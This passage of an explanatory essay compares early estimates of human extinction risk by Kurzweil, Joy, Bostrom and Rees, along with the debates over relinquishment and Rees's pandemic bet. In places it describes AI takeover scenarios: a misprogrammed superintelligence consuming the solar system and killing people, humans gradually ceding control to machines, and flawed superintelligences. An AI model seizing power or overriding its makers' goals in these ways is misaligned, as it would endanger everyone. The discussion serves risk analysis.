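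Joy copied the phrase accurately and kept the remark about optimism, but he applied the phrase to "we" and left out both Kurzweil's time frame of one century and Leslie's of five. Readers who saw the two estimates side by side therefore could not tell that Leslie's covered a period five times as long as Kurzweil's.

### What counts as making it through

In the epilogue, Kurzweil described the stages he expected life to pass through on a planet where technology develops. A species invents tools that improve from one generation to the next, then computers, which soon overtake it. Finally, it merges with them, moving its minds into machines one region of the brain at a time. He first called the merger inevitable, then withdrew the word because a species might destroy itself first. A planet makes it through if it reaches the merger before then.

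Kurzweil listed several ways to fail, including nuclear war. A fault or sabotage might stop nanobots, robots built atom by atom, from switching off their own reproduction, and larger robots that copied themselves might harm their creators. Engineered biological viruses might kill the species before the merger, and software viruses would become more dangerous as people moved their thinking into computers. His estimate covers all of these dangers together, so it contains no separate figure for AI. It is slightly narrower than an all-cause estimate because he left out natural disasters. He expected future intelligence to destroy any approaching asteroid.

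Making it through is a different outcome from avoiding extinction:

| What happens | Do biological humans survive? | Does the planet make it through? |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway nanobots consume all living things | No | No |
| Nuclear war ends technological civilisation but leaves survivors | Yes | No |
| Everyone moves into machines and no biological people remain | No | Yes |
| People agree to stop developing the dangerous technologies | Yes | Kurzweil did not allow for this |

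The last row matters most for the dispute with Joy. Kurzweil wrote that only the destruction of the whole evolutionary process could stop the exponential growth of technology. He therefore did not give a probability for the future Joy wanted, in which people deliberately limit technological development.

Kurzweil's picture of success would not have reassured Joy either. In his chapter on 2099, software-based humans vastly outnumber those who still think with neurons. The law protects people without enhancements, but Molly, an imaginary woman whom Kurzweil interviews throughout the book, says they are "not that easy to find anymore". She also recalls "serious incidents" with nanobots and an unexplained loss of 90 percent of the capacity of the network she lives on. These conversations are fiction, and partly jokes, but they suggest that Kurzweil did not expect the merger to end the danger.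 His odds cover only the pivotal century, not later ones.

Kurzweil's "better than even" chance of survival is consistent with a risk of 49 percent this century, well above Leslie's 30 percent over five centuries. It is also consistent with a risk of 1 percent, although someone who believed that would be unlikely to choose such a weak phrase. Kurzweil's joke about being an optimist also suggests that he thought other people would give worse odds.

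Kurzweil may have meant the figure as roughly a proportion of planets. He believed that intelligent life was probably plentiful, that the failures "must have occurred many times", and that a sea of nanobots must already cover some planets. But nobody has observed any of those planets, so his estimate is a subjective probability like Leslie's. Joy quoted a similar passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan, in which some civilisations pass safely through a "time of perils" and others perish, but Sagan did not guess how many survive.

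### Kurzweil's reasons for optimism

Kurzweil based his forecasts on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that progress speeds up because each generation of technology helps people build the next. By his account, computers doubled in speed every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and every year by the late 1990s. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he extended this to technology as a whole. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of its opening years.

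Kurzweil thought the process was almost impossible to stop, because every small improvement is profitable. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he gave the example of his own speech-recognition company, which could sell the previous version of its software for perhaps a quarter of the current version's price and couldn't give away the one before that. He also calculated that if brains were a thousand times more complex than he assumed, machines would match them only about nine years later than he predicted. He had little doubt that superhuman machines would arrive, so his estimate is barely conditional on their arrival.

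Accelerating technology brings weapons sooner as well as cures and gives people less time to get used to either, so acceleration alone is no reason to expect survival. Kurzweil knew this, and his optimism depended on two further claims, one about who the superhuman machines would be and the other about how well people could defend themselves.

Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations a second. He expected that figure to hardly change, and machines to pass it well before 2050. But he thought we should still consider machine intelligence human, because it would derive entirely from human civilisation. He also expected nanobots in the brain to let people add to their own minds, and said the nanobots could leave on command. In a set of questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would match the range and subtlety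 of human intelligence within a quarter of a century, and that the result would be "an intimate merger".

If people become the superhuman machines, the machines have nobody left to replace. This answers Good and Vinge only if the merger comes early enough, because a machine with no human mind in it could become superhuman first. Kurzweil's trends don't show which will happen sooner. Kurzweil himself described a danger that merging creates. A government, an extremist group or one clever individual could put trillions of nanobots into a water supply and use them to watch or even control what people think.

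He began his discussion of defences with accidents. He argued that engineers can make software extremely reliable when lives depend on it, as with autopilots and hospital equipment, and noted that none of the world's tens of thousands of nuclear weapons had ever exploded by mistake. He admitted that this was "not entirely convincing", partly because his own products sometimes crashed. He considered deliberate attacks a bigger danger, and proposed defending against them with more of the same technology: antiviral drugs for engineered viruses, and good nanobots to hunt down bad ones. He conceded that trillions of machines fighting each other could cause a great deal of collateral damage.

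Kurzweil's evidence that defences can keep up came from computer viruses. When these first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. Instead, antivirus software improved along with them, and the damage remained a small fraction of the benefit of computers. He anticipated the reply that computer viruses don't kill anyone, and claimed that this strengthened his case, because people release nonlethal viruses more freely and take less trouble to stop them. They would respond far more seriously to a deadly one.

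He is probably right that people would try harder, but a defence against extinction also has to meet a much higher standard. If a defence stops 99 percent of attacks, and there are 100 independent attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. That would be an excellent record against computer viruses, because people can clean up after one that gets through. If a single success could kill everybody, the same record would probably mean extinction, and the damage could not be weighed against the benefits because nobody would survive to enjoy them.

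### Joy's argument from self-replication

Joy met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, after a technology conference, and listened to him argue with John Searle about whether robots could be conscious. Until then, Joy had regarded intelligent robots as science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, and after reading it Joy was sure that Kurzweil was "understating the probability of a bad outcome". Joy had therefore rejected Kurzweil's optimism well before he quoted his odds.

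Joy grouped together genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Their products could all copy themselves, which in his view made them worse than nuclear weapons. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, but one robot can become many. The size of the disaster then no longer depends on how much the attacker built, and a single engineered germ or nanobot might do as much harm as a million.

Self-replication also changes who can cause a disaster. Building an atomic bomb took rare materials, closely guarded information and, usually, a government. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, which people can copy freely, so small groups or even individuals could cause destruction on a scale that only states could before. Because the developers were companies seeking profit rather than armies working in secret laboratories, it would be hard to restrict access to the dangerous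 parts.

Joy expected all this soon. In 1999 a physicist friend had told him that electronics built from single molecules was now practical, which removed his main reason to think computers would stop improving around 2010. He now expected machines a million times as powerful as a personal computer by 2030. That seemed enough for an intelligent robot, and he thought it was "only a small step" from there to a species of robots that built improved copies of themselves. Moravec's forecasts, which he had also been reading, gave similar dates. Joy had spent his career as a software engineer trying to make computers reliable, with limited success, and he thought people tended to overestimate their ability to design things.

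The argument is strongest for biology, because germs already copy themselves. It is weaker for robots. A robot needs metal, chips and electricity to reproduce, and in 2000 these came from an enormous network of mines and factories that no robot could run. A robot that could take over that network, or do without it, would have to be extremely capable already, so its intelligence would be as much of a worry as its ability to reproduce.

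Joy's other worry about machines was that people would come to depend on them, which would not require self-replication. The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled him most was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with bombs he sent in protest against technology. Kaczynski had argued that machines would not need to seize power, because people would hand over one decision after another to machines that made better ones, until society was too complicated to run without them and switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski's crimes insane but saw some merit in this argument, which describes a takeover that people might well survive.

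### How Joy used the two estimates

Joy introduced the estimates roughly halfway through the essay, after retelling the story of the atomic bomb. He asked how much danger people faced "in our time" from nuclear weapons and the newer technologies together, and how high the risk of extinction was. He answered with Leslie's and Kurzweil's estimates, which he called "not encouraging", and added that they left out many horrible outcomes short of extinction.

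Joy then considered moving into space, but this would abandon most people on Earth, and the danger might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanobots, a sort of immune system for the planet, but Joy feared that it could attack the living things it was supposed to protect. He thought the new technologies were too powerful for anyone to build shields against them in time. The only realistic choice he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

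Joy used Kurzweil's figure fairly. Both men had the same century in mind and listed nearly the same dangers. Readers had good reason to worry if an enthusiast for these technologies put humanity's odds only slightly above 50 percent, which is the most natural reading of his phrase.

Leslie's figure changed more in Joy's essay. Joy left out the five-century period it covered, so it looked like an answer to a question about "our time". If the risk were spread evenly over the five centuries, which is not how Leslie saw it, it would be about 2 percent for the thirty years that Joy expected to pass before intelligent robots were possible. Joy also presented Leslie's tentative remark as something Leslie had "concluded", and used a total that included natural disasters to answer a question about technologies.

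Joy remarked that neither estimate included outcomes short of extinction. This is true of Leslie's estimate but doubtful for Kurzweil's, because Kurzweil would apparently have counted a nuclear war that left survivors but prevented the merger as a failure to make it through.

Joy also mentioned a third probability in the essay, but did not compare it with the other two. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. By Joy's account, they went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. A risk of 30 percent is 100,000 times as large, but the physicists based their calculation on what they knew about nuclear reactions, and nobody could make a similar calculation about robots.

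Joy did not strictly need either estimate. He had already asked whether people should proceed with great caution if extinction was "a likely, or even possible, outcome", and a mere possibility can justify caution. Giving up research that might cure cancer is harder to justify. That decision depends on how much lower the risk would be if people tried to give the research up, which even an accurate estimate of the total risk does not show.

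### Whether relinquishment could work

Joy's main precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally, reasoning that they were hard to develop but easy for others to copy, and an international convention banned them in 1972. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. Joy admitted that limits on commercial technologies would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, and that companies and citizens would resist the loss of secrecy and privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

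Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real and thought that he and Joy differed only over how narrowly to draw the limits. He considered giving up all technology, as Kaczynski wanted, neither desirable nor feasible. He thought the same of giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because that field was the result of a thousand separate efforts to make things smaller. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would end up with all the expertise, and would mean telling cancer patients that research on their treatment had stopped.

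Kurzweil instead supported what he called "fine grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, asking engineers not to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which a nanobot has to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server. If something goes wrong, the operators stop sending the instructions. Nobody can control a germ this way, because living cells carry their own DNA.

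These limits would mainly prevent accidents. A terrorist would simply build a nanobot that carried its own instructions, as Kurzweil recognised in a later essay, *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*. He concluded that people would need a nanotechnological immune system, which would itself have to reproduce to keep up with the attackers. This is hard to reconcile with the guideline he had endorsed, and it gives some support to Joy's objection that the shield would be as dangerous as the thing it was meant to stop. But Joy's proposed ban would leave everyone else without a shield if some people ignored it.

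The philosopher Max More was much harsher. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them health, wealth and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. Since careless and malevolent people would carry on regardless, he thought open societies should develop the technologies faster and put more effort into defences.

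More put the chance of successful worldwide relinquishment at "practically zero" and thought that partial relinquishment would make disaster more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk of extinction is 30 percent if research continues, 10 percent if everyone stops, and 40 percent if only responsible people stop. If p is the chance that everyone stops, attempting relinquishment gives a risk of 40 − 30p percent, which is below 30 percent only if p is greater than one-third. Joy and More could agree on every danger and still reach opposite conclusions, because Joy thought worldwide relinquishment was difficult but possible and More thought it was hopeless.

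Joy had some answers to this. He thought conditions were better than in the 1940s, because no implacable enemy was forcing anyone to race. He also considered an arms race in the new technologies perhaps the greatest risk of all, because such races are very hard to stop once they begin. More's advice to speed up might well start one. But Joy never explained how to persuade a government that believed its rivals were cheating.

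More objected on moral grounds that delay would also lead to deaths. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time, and accused Joy of ignoring billions of people whom the new technologies might save. Those deaths are a real loss, but the species continues because others are born, whereas extinction also prevents every later life. More added that he valued the search for knowledge and the overcoming of human limits above "mere survival", and so would not necessarily favour relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival. An estimate of risk therefore could not settle this part of his disagreement with Joy.

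Max More was less careful with Joy's text. He wrote that Joy's fears began with a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec, although Joy had said it was between Kurzweil and Searle. He also complained that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's idea of merging with machines, but Joy did discuss it and thought people who moved into machines were more likely than not to lose their humanity. More accused Joy of wanting to halt robotics and AI altogether, although Joy had proposed limits only on technologies that were "too dangerous" and approved of some genetically engineered crops. Joy invited this misunderstanding by never listing the technologies he wanted to stop.

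John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid made a different objection in a reply in 2000. They thought Joy had tunnel vision, because he followed technologies into the future as if society would stay the same. Governments, courts, markets and public protest shape a technology while it develops. One of their examples was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable until the public turned against it.

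Joy had used the same example. He noted that the public seemed to be rejecting unlabelled genetically modified food, but that the US government had already approved about 50 such crops and more than half of the world's soybeans contained genes from other species. People had reacted after the crops were in the fields. That may be soon enough for a harm that develops slowly and visibly, but Joy feared one that could spread by itself after a single mistake. He warned that people who waited until the last moment to do the right thing might lose the chance to do it. Brown and Duguid's argument is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of disaster, but it is less reassuring about dangers that give no warning.

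Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, doubted that such machines were close. He had worked on self-replicating systems as a graduate student, and he pointed out that nobody had built one in the half-century since the mathematician John von Neumann first described how it might work. A machine able to survive in the wild would be harder still. He also thought that anyone clever enough to build one could make it incapable of mutating. This is a fair reply to the fear of accidents with nanobots, but it does not address someone who wants the machine to spread, or engineered viruses, which already replicate. Toth-Fejel expected people to "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes", which seems similar to Kurzweil's "better than even chance".

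### Kurzweil's position since 2005

Kurzweil used almost the same words again in his answer to *What Are You Optimistic About?* (2007), where he ranked his expectations from confidence through optimism to hope. He was confident that technology would solve the problems of energy, disease and poverty within twenty years. He was only optimistic that "we will make it through without suffering an existential catastrophe", and merely hopeful that the attacks of 11 September 2001 would not be repeated.

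Kurzweil named two existential threats, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and did not list AI separately. By then he and Joy were working together and had proposed a system that would detect a new virus, read its genes, design a drug or vaccine and begin production within days. Kurzweil noted that scientists had needed five years to sequence HIV and could now sequence a virus in a day or two, but nobody had yet built the rest of the system.

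Ten years later, in a 2017 interview with Fortune, he did include AI. He called biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI "potentially existential risks", but said that technology has historically helped people more than it has hurt them. That record is weak evidence about extinction, since technology could help people for centuries and then kill everyone, though it is a reasonable argument about ordinary harms such as house fires, his own example.

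Joy had called Kurzweil's vision a utopia, but Kurzweil rejected the word. In an interview for the American Foundation for the Blind, he said the future was "not going to be utopia any more than it is today", because technology would amplify people's destructive side along with everything else. He still expected the benefits to outweigh the harms.

His views have changed little since. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, a review of his 2024 book, found his tone and expectations much the same as twenty years earlier. He now expects the singularity some time in the 2040s, compared with 2045 in his 2005 book. *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page that collects his statements from 2022 to 2025, includes a talk in which he predicted human-level AI by 2029. He does not appear to have published a percentage for humanity's survival, so "better than even" remains the closest he has come to one.

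## Nick Bostrom's 25 percent and Martin Rees's even odds

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom surveyed at length what might go wrong and judged it unreasonable not to give existential disaster a substantial probability. He wrote that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided" and that the best estimate might be considerably higher, though he called this his subjective opinion. He was well aware of the earlier estimates, since Leslie had commented on the paper before publication and Joy had discussed it with him.

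A year later Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting the century. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner tried to treat catastrophes as an economist would, by weighing the cost of a disaster against the cost of preventing it.

### What the 25 percent covers

Bostrom's figure is a lower bound on the risk from all dangers combined, and it covers many more outcomes than Leslie's figure. He sorted existential disasters into four groups, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". In the table, "posthuman" refers to a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours.

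| Group | What happens | Where machine intelligence comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | A badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunch | Humans live on but can never become posthuman | Only in a footnote, about a machine that holds humanity back |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arrives, but a very narrow and undesirable one | A flawed superintelligence, a human mind running on a computer that takes over, or a small group that controls the first superintelligence |
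| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value | Competition among machine minds that can copy themselves |

Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang, but he gave shrieks a "substantial probability". Someone could therefore accept his 25 percent while putting extinction at only 10 percent and a shriek at 15.

One of Bostrom's crunches is a world in which technology stops advancing because the next steps are too hard. He would count this as a disaster even if people lived there contentedly for a million years. Joy's relinquishment could lead to something similar if people took it far enough and never reversed it, so Bostrom's 25 percent might include a future that Joy would have welcomed.

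The figure also has no deadline, so it could describe very different levels of risk. A constant risk of 0.1 percent a century would take nearly 29,000 years to add up to 25 percent, while a 25 percent risk in a single century is 250 times as high. Bostrom probably had something closer to the second in mind, because in the next paragraph he discussed the greatest risks over "a couple of centuries or less". *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) restated the estimate as one for "this century", but it would be inaccurate to attribute that date to the 2002 paper.

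### The place of AI among the dangers

Bostrom ranked eleven bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, though he offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, and a badly programmed superintelligence. He then listed an engineered germ, an accident with nanotechnology, something unforeseen, a physics experiment gone wrong, natural disease, an asteroid or comet, and runaway global warming. He left out several of Leslie's entries, including supernovae and volcanoes, because he thought them too unlikely to wipe out humanity.

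Bostrom put nanotechnology first because he thought a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to build than a defence against one. Until somebody built that defence, a single malicious person could destroy the biosphere. Even afterwards, states with nanotechnology might begin an arms race in which each had a strong reason to strike first.

Bostrom was more cautious about the risk of extinction from nuclear war. He doubted that such a war would kill everyone, but thought nobody could be sure it wouldn't. In a footnote he recorded two much older estimates. President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even". John von Neumann, who helped to design early American nuclear strategy, reportedly thought it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. Taken literally, von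 Neumann's remark puts the chance of human extinction at 100 percent, but Bostrom had it second hand, and it may have been only a gloomy aside.

Bostrom's fourth danger is recognisably the modern worry about AI. He used "superintelligence" to mean much the same as Good's ultraintelligent machine. The people who build the first one might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to wipe out humanity, if its intellectual advantage gives it enough power. He imagined asking such a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. It treats a step towards a goal as the goal itself, and kills people without malice because they are made of matter it can use.

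Kevin Warwick had described a machine uprising, and Bostrom cited his book as a defence of the idea that humans would lose a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability. Bostrom called the probability of this "extremely small". He took more seriously the danger from a single mind so far ahead of humans that there would be no real war.

The ranking is weak evidence of how large he thought this danger was. The fourth item in a list ordered by size can't be more than a quarter of the total, since three others are at least as large. If bangs made up the whole 25 percent, a badly programmed superintelligence would account for at most 6.25 percent. But 25 percent was Bostrom's minimum, and he listed flawed superintelligence again among the shrieks, where he put no limit on its probability. We can infer only that in 2002 he did not consider AI the most likely cause of extinction.

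The example also fits awkwardly into his own scheme. He defines a bang as the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, and a superintelligence built by people would itself be such life. If it survived, its takeover would not strictly be a bang, even if every human died. It would still be an existential disaster under the second half of his definition of existential risk, because a solar system full of calculating machinery is presumably a drastic loss of potential.

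### From the list to the number

Bostrom described two ways to estimate humanity's chances of survival. The direct way is to give each possible disaster a probability, add the probabilities and subtract the total from one. Leslie had avoided adding because his total might have passed 100 percent. Bostrom's total can't exceed 100 percent if each number is the probability that a given disaster comes first, because only one can come first.

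Bostrom did not add up the risks from the individual dangers. He ranked the dangers without giving any of them a probability, and eleven bangs ranked in the same order could have a total risk of 2 percent or 90 percent.

The indirect way is to look for general facts about the world that limit how optimistic anyone can be. Bostrom discussed several, beginning with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations in such a large universe. He used the economist Robin Hanson's idea of a Great Filter. Somewhere between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space, there must be at least one step that hardly any planet gets past. We have already been lucky if that step is behind us, perhaps at the origin of life or of complex cells, but if it lies ahead, nearly every civilisation like ours fails to get past it.

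Bostrom thought the filter could easily be behind us, so we can infer little from the argument about our prospects. We could infer much more if somebody found life that had evolved independently on another planet. Suppose a person is 90 percent sure that the filter is in the past, divides this equally among nine evolutionary steps, and gives the remaining 10 percent to the future. A probe then finds fossils on Mars of creatures that had passed seven of the nine steps. Those seven steps can't be very difficult, so none of them is the filter. The other two have 20 percent between them, against 10 percent for the future, so the chance that the filter is ahead rises to one in three. Bostrom therefore thought such a discovery would be bad news, and especially depressing if the creatures were advanced.

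He next considered how our own existence affects what we can observe. He thought the doomsday argument did not apply to our situation, so he didn't use it. But he warned against taking comfort from humanity's long survival, because we could not have observed a history in which humanity died out, an effect known as the anthropic shadow. This weakens one reason for optimism but gives no figure for the risk.

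Bostrom's own simulation argument was the most pessimistic of the indirect arguments. A posthuman civilisation would have enough computing power to run huge numbers of detailed simulations of its ancestors, and the people in them would not know they were simulated. If many civilisations did this, nearly everyone with experiences like ours would be living in a simulation. So at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisation at our stage becomes posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisation runs many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

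Anyone who rejects the third possibility has to accept one of the others, and the first is a disaster in Bostrom's sense. But the argument doesn't establish how to divide belief among the three. Someone who divided it equally would put the first at 33 percent, which is more than Bostrom's minimum. Someone who thought that advanced civilisations would have better things to do than run such simulations, or would forbid them as cruel, might put the first at 2 percent. The argument could have made Bostrom more pessimistic, but he didn't explain by how much.

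Finally, he considered whether psychological biases were a reason to adjust people's estimates. He suspected a "good-story bias", in which films and novels make dramatic disasters seem more plausible than dull ones. Many films show heroes fighting off robots, but hardly any show humanity suddenly dying out. Correcting for this bias would lower estimates of the risk from robot wars and raise estimates for less dramatic extinctions, and might increase the total. He also cited a survey in which nearly half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading people in their field, which suggests that people are too optimistic about themselves. However, he found the research contradictory and cautioned against applying findings about personal risks to human extinction.

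Bostrom wrote that he had no room to explain in detail how these arguments combined with the list. In the published paper, the Fermi paradox gives only hints, the doomsday argument plays no part, the simulation argument depends on how belief is divided, which he did not specify, and the psychology is unclear. No calculation connects any of this to 25 percent, so a reader could accept the whole paper and still put the probability at 5 percent or 60 percent. The figure is, as Bostrom described it, an informed opinion.

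### Why 1 percent would be enough

Bostrom's main conclusion did not depend on the 25 percent estimate. He wrote that even if the probability were only about 1 percent, the subject would "still merit very serious attention because of how much is at stake". There were about six billion people in 2002, so a 1 percent chance of extinction meant an expected 60 million deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War. That figure excludes future generations, and Bostrom thought the loss of their lives made extinction far worse.

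Bostrom gave other reasons for singling out existential risks in the journal version of the paper. People normally learn to manage dangers by trial and error, which can't work for a disaster that leaves no second attempt. Preventing such a disaster also benefits every country and every later generation, so each country is tempted to leave the expense to others. He complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks.

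Bostrom's rule of thumb, "Maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Under this rule, lowering the risk from 25 percent to 24 is as valuable as lowering it from 2 percent to 1. An estimate of the overall risk helps to get people's attention, but choosing what to do depends more on how much each action would reduce that risk.

### Superintelligence as protection

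Bostrom thought nobody could reliably ban a profitable technology, but that people might influence the order in which technologies arrived. He proposed "differential technological development", which meant delaying dangerous technologies and hurrying those that protect against other dangers. He put superintelligence in the second group despite its dangers. It could advise governments, and it would speed up work on defences against nanobots, shortening the dangerous period before those defences were ready. Nanotechnology would do little in return to make superintelligence safer. He also argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point "no matter what".

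Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of disaster whenever it arrives. Nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk if it comes first, but only 2 percent if a friendly superintelligence is already there to help. Building superintelligence first gives a total risk of 1 − (0.9 × 0.98), or about 12 percent. Building nanotechnology first gives 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19 percent. Superintelligence ranks fourth among the causes of extinction, but the overall risk is lower if it arrives before nanotechnology.

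The weak point in Bostrom's argument is the assumption that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever people build it. If a few more decades of research would cut its risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, building it second would be safer, with a total risk of about 11 percent. Bostrom didn't consider this possibility in that part of the paper, although his example of a badly programmed machine describes a mistake that better-informed programmers might avoid. His view is close to Good's belief that survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but Bostrom had also just listed such a machine as a possible cause of extinction.

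### Whether Bostrom has since given a figure for AI

Bostrom does not appear to have published a percentage for AI alone. People who follow his work recall him putting the risk of doom below 50 percent in a lecture on his book *Superintelligence* (2014), or believing at about that time that it was below 20 percent. Both figures are second-hand, and they are upper bounds rather than estimates.

One number from his recent work could easily pass for an estimate. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when it would be worth launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everybody, it raises life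 expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. This is the risk at which launching and never launching come out equal, and Bostrom did not claim that the real risk was anywhere near it. The threshold also depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the same formula would put it at 33 percent.

The model counts only people who already exist. Someone who also cares about later generations would accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living. Bostrom left that analysis for another time. In more detailed versions of the model, the risk falls as safety research advances, a possibility his 2002 argument left out. The best delay in those versions was usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk was very high and research was slow. When he posted *Optimal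 Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

Bostrom had already raised the concern for people now alive in 2002, when he observed that if a good future must include them, then 150,000 deaths a day were already part of an existential disaster. He set the idea aside at the time because it depended on a hard question about value. In 2026 he based a whole paper on this idea, which resembles Max More's complaint about "serial extinction". In an interview that year, reported in Futurism's *Matrix Math*, he called himself a "fretful optimist", a description that, like Kurzweil's optimism, is hard to convert into a percentage.

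### Rees's even odds

In 2003 Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, published his estimate in a book titled *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. He put the chance that civilisation in its present form would last until 2100 at "no better than 50-50". Tickell (2003) quotes this estimate and disagrees with it in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*.

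The book's title and subtitle were more frightening than Rees's estimate. According to Tickell, the title originally ended with a question mark, which was removed before publication. The British subtitle, *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, turned an estimate about civilisation into one about the species.

Rees corrected this himself in an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*. When the interviewer called even odds of survival "horrendous", he replied that he meant the survival of civilisation, and that he thought it "unlikely that everyone is going to be wiped out". He explained the figure as a 50 percent chance of a setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. People quote it as his estimate of extinction, but he didn't say how unlikely he thought extinction was.

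Even his two versions differ slightly. If a civilisation suffered a terrible setback but recovered within a few decades, as parts of Europe did after 1945, that would count under his wording in the interview, but perhaps not under the wording in the book, which requires present civilisation to end.

*The Future of Humanity* did not reflect this correction. In it, Bostrom reported Rees as giving no better than even odds "that we shall survive the twenty-first century", and therefore called him more pessimistic than Leslie. But Rees may well have been more optimistic than Leslie about extinction. Bostrom also suggested that people who consider the threats severe are more likely to write books about them, so the published estimates might be higher than those of experts in general.

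Rees's main argument was that new technology, above all biotechnology, might let a single person cause a disaster that spread through a closely connected world. Few people have ever wanted to cause mass destruction, and until recently those few could not do much. Even odds over the 97 years left in the century amount to a risk of about 0.7 percent a year. If a million people had the means to cause such a disaster, a yearly chance of only about one in 140 million per person would be enough to produce that risk.

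AI seems to have had little to do with the estimate. In his review *Apocalypse Now*, Grayling summarised the book's subject as error and terror "in the nuclear, biological and environmental spheres". Tickell sorted the threats into actions by governments, actions by groups driven by ideology, and accidents by scientists, such as one involving a particle accelerator. In the Vision interview, Rees mentioned electronic brain implants as something that might change human nature, but he called information technology "benign" because it improved people's lives without using up more raw materials. He was talking about sustainability, not intelligent machines, but he would probably not have used that word if he had attributed much of the 50 percent risk to computers.

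### The bet on a biological disaster

Rees also made a public bet on a smaller disaster. On the website Long Bets, he predicted that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before 2021. Ostertag gives the detailed terms in *All We Have Is Each Other*. "Bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, and the count would be the highest number reported by any of three health authorities.

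The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017. In their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), Rees put the stake at $400, with the winnings going to charity, and said he fervently hoped to lose. Pinker argued that very few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a germ. He also thought gloomy forecasts are encouraged because people treat pessimists as serious and optimists as naive. Finally, he considered any extreme and specific kind of event unlikely if it has never happened before.

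Pinker's last point is sound as a general rule but weaker when the means of causing the event are new. Nobody had destroyed a city with a single bomb before 1945, for example. Rees replied that gains in health and wealth come slowly, while a rare disaster can wipe out years of them at once, so a long record of improvement may give false comfort.

Covid-19 killed more than a million people in the second half of 2020. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had jumped from an animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. Pinker and Rees agreed to wait because they could not rule out a leak.

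The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, which the science writer Matt Ridley wrote shortly before the final deadline, describes the terms Rees and Pinker agreed on in 2022. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Ridley, who thinks Rees deserved to win, went through the list and expected none of the agencies to take a position. On those terms Pinker almost certainly won. By the time Ridley wrote, though, Pinker put the probability of a leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards one.

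The result is very weak evidence about Rees's even odds. A million casualties were about one in 7,800 of the people alive in 2020, and civilisation survived a considerably larger disaster. The bet is more useful as a warning about estimates for particular causes. Rees and Pinker could not establish the cause of the disaster, even though they had defined the event, the number of victims and the dates, and it was one of the most closely studied disasters in history.

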